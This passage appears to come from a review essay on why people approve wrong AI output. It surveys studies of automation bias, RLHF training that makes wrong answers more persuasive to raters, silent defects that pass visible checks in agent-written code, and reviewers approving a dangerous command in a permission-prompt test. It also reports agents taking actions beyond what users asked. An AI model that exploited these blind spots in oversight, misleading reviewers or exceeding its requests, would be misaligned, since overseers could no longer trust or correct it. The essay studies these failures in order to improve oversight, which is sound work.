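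The researchers asked half the participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others could simply mark it as wrong. The main finding was that those who had to supply a figure rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more errors. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though accuracy did not differ in a fuller statistical model. The extra work therefore seems to have made people less ready to reject any suggestion, without making them worse at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

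Approval prompts often have the same imbalance. Approving takes one click, while refusing may mean explaining the problem, finding another way to do the task, or doing it by hand. This should raise the miss rate for every kind of error. It would do the most harm where wrong actions cause serious damage and needless refusals cause little, because accepting slightly more correct actions brings little benefit there.

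### What makes people more or less likely to follow wrong advice

Expertise seems to help people reject wrong advice, but not enough to rely on. When the suggestion was wrong in the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, presumably because they saw evidence in the images that beginners missed. They still graded most of those images incorrectly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often.

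The same review reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check independently. This may be the factor most relevant to errors that look correct, since a reviewer can find them only by doing extra work. Sánchez suggests that this pattern could explain why AI has helped doctors more with detecting cancers and polyps than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a marked area of an image by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis because no study in the review directly compared easy and difficult checks.

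According to Parasuraman and Manzey, people also watch an automated system less closely when they have other things to do. The students in the cockpit experiment had to track a moving target throughout, which may be one reason they looked at the gauges so little. A person who approves an agent's actions is often busy with other work, since people usually use agents to free up time.

Evidence on motivation is mixed. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students they held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy. But in the emissions study, offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. The bonus was small and most participants could not win it, and a chance of extra money is different from having to justify a decision. Motivation should help most when reviewers would otherwise not look, but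 it can't give them evidence that the screen doesn't show or knowledge that they don't have.

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken the AI course, but flawed advice still misled them. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from the AI do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

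A more promising idea is to have people make their own decision before they see the advice, so that they have something to compare it with. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other designs that discourage quick agreement, such as delaying the advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

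For the supplier payment, the reviewer could enter the bank account number from the company's own records before seeing the agent's proposal, which would make any mismatch obvious. But this method works only if her answer is independent of the agent's. If she takes the account number from the same forged email, the two will agree and she will be more confident than before. The method is also laborious for complicated work. To decide in advance what a long code change should contain, a programmer would have to do much of the job she gave the agent.

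### When people reject good advice

People sometimes trust automated advice too little. Beck and colleagues cite 2015 work by Berkeley Dietvorst and co-authors showing that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than humans overall. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

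*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which fifty physicians worked through difficult cases. Sánchez gives their median scores as 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access would have done much better by copying its answers. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, but they may also have asked the model poor questions, and the trial did not measure which.

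People can distrust an automated aid and still over-rely on it, as the cockpit students did when they underrated the aid and followed it anyway. In the emissions study, participants with a more negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. That trade-off was worthwhile in a task where more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, but it would be much less worthwhile for an agent whose proposals are nearly always right.

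Algorithm aversion also depends on people noticing the mistakes. An agent that tries to delete the production database will probably make its user wary, but if she unsuspectingly approves a payment to the wrong account, she has no reason to trust the agent less. Beck and colleagues gave some participants three wrong suggestions at the start and others three correct ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups judged the next seven. This may be because participants who missed the early errors learned nothing from them, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

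## Experiments on convincing but wrong text and code

In most of the automation experiments, the wrong advice was a grade, a figure or a short directive. AI systems now also write arguments, messages and programs, which can look correct in two ways. Surface plausibility comes from presentation, such as fluent wording, tidy formatting and a confident tone. Structural plausibility comes from content that passes the checks a reviewer would normally run. A wrong payment request with a polished note has surface plausibility, and it also has structural plausibility if the supplier, invoice number and amount match the company's records.

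A reviewer can catch errors under a polished surface by checking the facts. Looking up a fabricated court citation, for example, reveals that the case doesn't exist. But the usual checks miss structurally plausible errors, such as the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted in a coding agent's work, so the reviewer needs a different check for those.

### How training can reward seeming right

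Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's outputs. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. The ratings stand in for what the developers want, which is often correctness.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Of its 50 wrong answers, 30 are visibly wrong and 20 are convincing. The raters approve every right answer, 20% of the visible errors and 80% of the convincing ones, so they approve 72 answers in total. If training then turns all the visible errors into convincing ones, the raters approve 90 answers, although the model still gets only 50 right. The miss rate, which is the share of wrong answers the raters approve, rises from 44% to 80%.

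Training the model to correct the visible errors would raise expected approval even more, by 0.8 per error, compared with 0.6 for making an error convincing. RLHF therefore doesn't have to produce misleading answers. The danger is greatest where the model has no good way to get the answer right, or where sounding right is much easier to learn than being right.

Raters may also see only part of what they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical post on this problem, argues that such raters can believe things are better than they are and give overly positive feedback.

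### The same wrong answer with a better argument

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge outputs that small language models produced before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), too long to read in that time, so they had to rely partly on the model's argument. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

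The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one that imitated human judgements of similar arguments and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. RLHF barely changed how often the language models were right, but people approved their outputs more often and accepted many more of the wrong ones.

| Task | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
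|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For the last two columns, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question in the reading task had only one wrong answer, so the model had picked the same answer both times and only its argument had changed. The rise of about 24 points is therefore good evidence that people miss an error more often when it is presented more convincingly. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since the readers used their full three minutes in both cases.

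Before training, the arguments were often easy to fault. One began by defending the first answer and ended by defending the second. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more persuasive. With the first reward model, readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

The programming task tested structural plausibility. Wrong programs written before training typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but some written after training passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests. In one example, the later program got past the reviewer and the earlier one did not, even though the later program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

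The researchers rewarded programs in this task for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because there were too few human ratings to use as the reward and reviewers in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Passing these two tests predicted a reviewer's verdict almost as well as another reviewer's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively). The result is therefore direct evidence about training a model to pass easy checks, but only indirect evidence about training it to win approval. The programs written after training were also harder to read, which led reviewers to rely more on testing and less on following the logic.

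### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues presented their method as a standard form of RLHF. After examining the code and rerunning part of the experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model in the reading task was never given the passage. It received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had little basis for rewarding a correct answer. The model in training did receive the passage, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and in 86% to 88% of cases it judged that they held too little information to answer the question. In most cases, then, the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, so persuasion was the main way to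 earn a higher reward.

They then repeated the training for the general-preference version with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result seems to depend on the model and prompt as well as the shortened passages.

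In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend both choices. They say shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check long sources. The second point is partly persuasive, because many real raters lack that time. But developers who want accurate models would try to avoid training them on questions they can't answer, and the original paper did not mention either limitation.

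The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it has much less effect on the finding about reviewers. Readers in the human study could see the whole passage, and they accepted the same wrong answers more often when the arguments were better, regardless of how the model came to write those arguments. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also found shortened inputs in about a third of the programming problems, but say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

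They consider it clear that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" became about 10% more common and empty rhetoric about 6% more common, with smaller increases in unverified claims and in statements that are true but misleading. These are measures of language, so they don't show how many errors a reviewer would have missed.

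In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and form, and they accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. But each round changed both the tasks and the scoring method, so the study can't isolate the effect of fluency.

### Programmers judging assertions

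An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets a condition and raises an error if it doesn't. Because assertions are short, some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written assertions instead of whole AI-written programs. This approach works only if people can tell good assertions from bad ones.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, could judge whether assertions about 26 short functions were correct. Each function came with one correct and one incorrect assertion, both written by older OpenAI models. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

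These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, much closer to the earlier example's 0.36 for an error that looks correct than to its 2.5 for a visible one. Rarity can't explain the misses, since about half of the assertions were wrong. Carelessness is unlikely to explain most of them either, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check and any answer made in under 20 seconds.

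The hardest example illustrates structural plausibility. The function takes two lists and returns their shared elements, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion holds for both examples in the function's documentation and fails only when the first list contains a shared element more than once. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion recognised the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

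Participants did almost the reverse with another function, rejecting both its incorrect and its correct assertion 82% of the time. They could barely tell right from wrong for either function, and the main difference was how readily they rejected assertions. Each of these percentages is based on only about 14 judgements, so the exact values are uncertain.

The researchers also added an English explanation to some of the assertions, which was closer to a test of surface plausibility. Even accurate explanations did not reliably improve judgement. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54%. This was clearly lower, statistically, than with accurate explanations, but not clearly lower than the 63% with no explanation. The incomplete explanations still raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 on a scale that ran up to 5. A short, readable summary in an agent's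 approval prompt might have a similar effect if it omits the detail that matters.

Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Those who caught errors may have spent the extra time confirming what they already suspected, so the difference doesn't show that slowing down would help reviewers catch more errors. In a follow-up study that supports this explanation, ten programmers talked through their reasoning, and those who thought an assertion was wrong often worked out a counterexample to confirm a suspicion they already had.

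The same follow-up suggests that errors are easiest to find when programmers can compare the assertion with the documentation clause by clause and see, for instance, that it never checks whether the inputs are integers. Programmers did worst when they relied on a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong. They did this in 12 of 50 judgements and were wrong in seven of them.

### Doctors reviewing drafted messages

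In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in which 20 practising primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained planted errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

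In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients that contained four errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the errors on average, and at least 13 missed each one. Only one doctor corrected all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

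Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Some of these doctors may have barely read them. But since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Those doctors are unlikely to have missed it because they didn't look at the draft at all.

The simulation is weaker evidence that plausibility caused the misses, because it had no group reviewing clumsier drafts with the same errors and it mixed surface plausibility with structural plausibility. Most doctors missed even the typing mistake, which a proofreader could catch, whereas people in the emissions study caught most typing mistakes. The doctors may have skimmed each message for its general sense, which would make a misspelt medicine almost as easy to overlook as a missed diagnosis.

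In both missed emergencies, the draft also left out the warning the patient needed. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to notice because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. But human review should not be dismissed, because in one study the paper cites, it cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many of those errors were probably visible, since speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context.

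### When checking raises confidence in a wrong answer

Most of the reviewers described so far worked quickly and from limited information. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave participants much more time and information. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. GPT-4's answers were correct for 75% of the questions, and participants knew that they were usually but not always right.

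After their research, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. The researchers attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims.

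A similar result could occur without much bias. A wrong answer may contain nine true statements and one false one, and a reviewer who checks four of the true ones has some reason to trust it more. Similarly, a reviewer who confirmed everything about the supplier payment except the bank account would be more confident in it. For such errors, which facts a reviewer checks matters more than how many.

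Recchia and colleagues gave half of the participants a list of questions to research, written by the same AI, but this did not improve accuracy. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A comparison group of ten people researched the problems without seeing any AI answer and got 73% right, about the same as the participants who saw the AI's answers. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 of those participants, and two scored lower than almost all of them.

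An earlier study by the same team was more encouraging. Its 192 participants could question an AI about similar problems, and half first read arguments for both possible answers. This half was more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong, although overall accuracy did not clearly improve. An argument for the other side gives a reviewer a reason to doubt an error that looks correct, and possibly a specific fact to check. The finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the later study with online research did not retest the method.

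### Trust after a visible mistake

People often trust an algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes. An AI that fails at something easy might seem especially untrustworthy, because people expect a competent system to get easy things right.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail at one, three or five of them. Some saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, others on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

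Seeing more failures reduced the average bid, from $0.27 after one to $0.21 after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams ($0.23) and failures on hard ones ($0.25). Failures on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI somewhat more, but this barely affected what they were willing to pay.

The interface showed people every failure, so the experiment measured their trust after they knew about an error. It didn't test whether they would have found the error themselves. The experiment suggests that reviewers respond mainly to how many errors they have noticed.

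### Whether expertise helped

These studies offer little evidence that experience protects reviewers from convincing errors. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice at writing assertions predicted accuracy. In the online research study, people with experience of medicine, law or invented languages did not do significantly better. Biro and colleagues studied only practising doctors, so they could not measure how much medical training helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to protect them. Wen and colleagues did not compare reviewers of different ability.

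Experience did help the radiologists in the mammography experiment, possibly because they had practised almost exactly the task being tested, whereas programmers seldom judge isolated assertions. Only one of the ten programmers who talked through their reasoning reported a lot of experience with assertions. Knowing the particular fact that exposes an error may matter more than general experience. For the supplier payment, a clerk who remembers the supplier's bank details could be a better reviewer than a finance director with twenty years' experience who has never seen them.

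## Experiments on people approving an agent's work

Someone approving an agent's work may have to judge an answer or a line of code and also follow what the agent did over many steps, often while busy with a task of their own. Three sets of experiments put people in roughly that position. In two of them, people who checked with some care still accepted a good deal of wrong work. In the third, which was far larger, most people approved a plainly dangerous command. The results suggest that these mistaken approvals have different causes, which call for different remedies.

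### Code that passed the visible checks

Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI tools. Several judged an agent's work by whether the result seemed to run. One said a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

The experiment that followed tested whether visible failures have that effect, and what happens without them. Each of the 36 participants did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another (it was wrong but passed the automated checks on screen), and was wrong and failed the checks in the third. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

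Participants could not hand over a task until the checks passed, so visible failures were very hard to ignore. The study therefore has no miss rate for visible errors to compare with its miss rate for silent defects.

Of the 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects, 28 (39%) ended with the defect fixed. The rate varied widely among the six defects.

| Task | What the code got wrong | Test that reveals it | Fixed |
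|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged back-to-back classes into one | One class ends exactly when the next starts | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Attendance | Listed each member in only one class | One member attends two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Equipment status | Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | Readings arrive out of time order | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | An earlier request appears lower in the list | 5 of 11 (45%) |
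| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | The same tag in different capitals | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Each percentage is based on 11 or 12 attempts, so it is uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce such a wide spread. The class-times defect was one extra character, a "<=" where the program needed "<". The billing task explicitly distinguished refunds from other amounts, which probably prompted more people to try a refund.

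The refund defect also shows how a sensible test can mislead. The code treated refunds like cancelled charges and left both out of the total, which is correct only for cancelled charges. A programmer who tested a cancelled charge would therefore see the right answer, and might reasonably feel surer that the code handled unusual cases well.

### Where the checking went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded how far each attempt got towards fixing a silent defect by testing.

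| Stage reached | All attempts (71) | Round one (36) | Round two (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory test | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced revealing evidence | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

By far the largest drop is between checking the agent's work and checking something relevant to the defect. Participants who checked something relevant fixed the defect in 26 of 40 attempts. The rest fixed it in only two of 31, by other means. Most people were willing to check, but many did not know what to look for. One participant ran the available tests and, when they passed, "assumed the solution was correct". Another asked the agent to write the tests and then ran them, in effect letting the agent decide which mistakes to look for.

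After seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, participants fixed 51% of the defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to check beyond the compulsory test. They improved most clearly at understanding the evidence, recognising the defect in 19 of the 20 attempts that exposed it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. A person who expects a defect is presumably less likely to explain away a strange result. One participant said the feedback had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

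Few people who approve an agent's actions get such a warning, so the first round is probably the better guide to ordinary work. Even that round may be too favourable, because the agent was wrong in two tasks out of three.

Participants were usually confident even when they had failed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts (79%). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when the researchers compared each person's ratings across tasks. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

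Participants who recognised a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that slower work finds more defects. Successful attempts also had longer stretches without typing, perhaps because people were reading and thinking. Software that measured diligence by clicks and keystrokes could easily rate careful reviewers as less diligent than careless ones.

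Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### After a visible failure

Overall, seeing the agent fail did not help participants find silent defects later. They fixed about two in five whether the silent defect came before or after a visible failure in the same round. But timing seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after the visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

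Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people check more carefully, and that a single success may be enough to undo this. This is plausible and fits what the interviewees had described. But if the effect had merely worn off, the success rate should have returned to roughly the 39% that participants managed when the silent defect came first. Instead it fell to one in 11, or 9%. The difference survived an adjustment for task difficulty, but those 11 attempts came from only six people, so chance probably accounts for some of it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an earlier failure gives little lasting protection, but much weaker evidence that the protection disappears after exactly one success.

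### Web research with a reasonable-looking process

Programmers can at least run the code an agent writes, but someone reviewing information it gathered from the web may have little more than its answer and trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check this kind of work in Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

The first study had participants run three tasks at once. In one, the agent calculated how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed but still did not arrive at the correct answer. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

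Another participant asked for extra dishes with a pizza. The agent's log listed three items added to the basket, and she believed it, although the basket held only two. She had checked the agent's work against the agent's own log, which contained the same mistake.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries: a flowchart of the sequence of steps, a cited summary that linked its statements to screenshots, or a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged wrong answers correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each type of summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so easier tasks could explain the differences.

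Some participants trusted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A good method does make a correct answer more likely, but an agent that follows a good plan and misreads one price leaves almost the same trace as one that reads every price correctly. A reviewer judging by the plan would have reason to be fairly confident in both answers and couldn't tell which was wrong.

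For the last study, the researchers built the specification into the ordinary trace. The new display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely.

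Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display, a difference that chance could easily produce. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. The whole gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new display.

With the new display, participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, instead of 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants, and the effect on speed could be zero.

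The tick marks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand but followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. Participants also tended to check the parts where a right answer would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

Hossain and colleagues also restated the user's request, and people gave far fewer wrong approvals with their fuller screen. Unlike the other display, theirs took its facts from a separate recorder of the agent's actions, not from the agent's description of them, and left people to judge whether the action broke the user's restriction. This may explain the better result, since a summary that repeats the agent's mistake can hardly help anyone find it, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the reason.

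### One dangerous command

The programmers and web reviewers had minutes for each decision, but people often spend only a few seconds on a permission prompt, which interrupts their other work. Anthropic tested this situation before it replaced such prompts with an automated check as the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

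Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it, a miss rate of 86%. With a sample this large, the margin of error is only about two percentage points in either direction.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable drift in real projects, where reviewers' approval of code from AI agents rose from 30.1% in early reviews to 36.8% in later ones.

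Habituation during the session also explains only a small part of the result. If testers had refused at the early rate throughout, about 179 of them would have stopped the command instead of 143, and some 870 would still have approved it. People who write software have seen a great many prompts, so many testers may have formed the habit before the session, and shorter sessions would do little to change it.

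The company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. Layers of review are weaker when they tend to miss the same errors. Here, 110 commands got past both the testers and the check, slightly more than the 100 or so expected if their misses were independent.

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Although Anthropic describes all the commands as clearly dangerous, some were probably harder than others for both people and software to recognise. It is also possible that the commands the check allowed were less dangerous. Nobody outside Anthropic can test these explanations, because the company has not published the commands.

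### Not looking, and not being able to tell

At face value, these results count against the idea that errors that look correct are especially hazardous, because the most visible error had the highest miss rate. Testers approved 86% of the plainly dangerous commands, while programmers left 61% of the silent defects in place and the web reviewers accepted 46% of the wrong answers.

However, the settings were very different, and people can catch visible problems much better when supervision is their only job. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34, who had to approve or refuse every action, approved 40% of the unrequested actions and 94% of the actions the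 task required. They needed only about eight seconds for each prompt.

| Study | What people were doing | How often the agent was wrong | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, with prompts as interruptions | One dangerous prompt per session | 86% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finishing code written by an agent | Two tasks in three, half of them silently | 61% of silent defects |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Judging approval requests | Half of requests | 55% |
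| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | Judging finished answers | Half of answers | 46% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Supervising an assistant | Seven actions in 18 | 40% |

The miss rate was highest where errors were rarest and reviewing was a side task, as research on attention and the low-prevalence effect would predict. The pattern is only weak evidence about how an error's resemblance to correct work affects the miss rate, because the rows differ in so many other ways.

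A simple model can reconcile the two kinds of result. An error gets approved either because the reviewer did not examine the action, or because she examined it and was convinced:

miss rate = share not examined + (share examined × miss rate among those examined)

Suppose a reviewer who examines an action always catches a visible error but misses 60% of convincing errors. Programmers left a similar share of silent defects in place.

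| Share of actions examined | Visible errors missed | Convincing errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 86% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 64% |

The top row reproduces Anthropic's result if everyone who read the command refused it. In that row, visible and convincing errors are almost equally likely to get through, and inattention alone causes most of the misses. The bottom row is closer to the programming experiment, where participants went beyond the required check in 65 of 71 attempts. The two kinds of error differ greatly in the bottom row, so inattention can hide the effect of an error's resemblance to correct work even though that effect is still present.

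Sending reviewers fewer and more important prompts might raise the share they examine from 14% to 90%. They would then miss 10% of visible errors instead of 86%, but they would still miss 64% of convincing errors, down from 94%. Reducing that 64% would require better evidence or better-informed reviewers. Improving the evidence alone would help very little if reviewers still examined only 14% of prompts, because they would miss 86% of errors even with perfect evidence.

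The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some idea of how much people's decisions can improve with better evidence. Participants approved 55.0% of violations with the conventional prompt, 43.3% when the screen added the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a complete log of earlier steps. The fullest screen only arranged those same facts around the consequence of the action. Participants approved 24.2% of violations with it, but this further improvement could be due to chance.

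The fuller screens may have worked partly by making people slow down. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 39 seconds with the full log. But people took 33 seconds with the arrangement that did best, less than with the full log, so extra time can't be the whole explanation.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 user reports of agents causing trouble with people's files. It found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31.

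### Participants, stakes and interests

The model's top row assumes that the 910 testers who approved the dangerous command did not examine it. Some may have read it, recognised the danger, and reasonably concluded that it did not matter or that the command was part of the exercise. The environment existed only for the study, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. People paid to complete a session also have a reason to finish it quickly.

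Others may have read the command without understanding it. The announcement describes the participants as professional testers, while a chart published with it, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), describes them as developers. Neither description shows how many could recognise a destructive command on sight. Anthropic does not report how long each tester spent on the prompt or any answers to a follow-up question about why they approved it, either of which would have helped to separate these explanations from plain inattention. The 86% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many failed to look. The fall in refusals over a session suggests that inattention was a large part of it, because testers are unlikely to have forgotten what a dangerous command looks like.

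Low stakes affected the programming experiment too. One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that more serious work would have received more checking. But participants must also have been more careful than usual in some ways, because they wore glasses that recorded their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate, and they learned halfway through which of their solutions had failed. Artificial conditions can raise or lower a miss rate, and it is hard to say which effect was stronger here.

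The experiments also covered a narrow range of people and tasks. Participants in the programming experiment were aged 19 to 35, and most rated their own Python skills as intermediate. They wrote single functions, and a defect would be harder to find in a large program. The web reviewers all worked at a large technology firm and knew about AI agents, and eight of the 12 people in the second study had already taken part in the first. Less experienced people might do worse, but someone who had planned to visit the aquarium might care more about the ticket price.

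Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, developed the automated check, and published the test in an announcement that argued for making the check the default a week later. This is not a strong reason to doubt that 143 testers refused, since a vendor recorded the decisions and the count leaves little room for interpretation.

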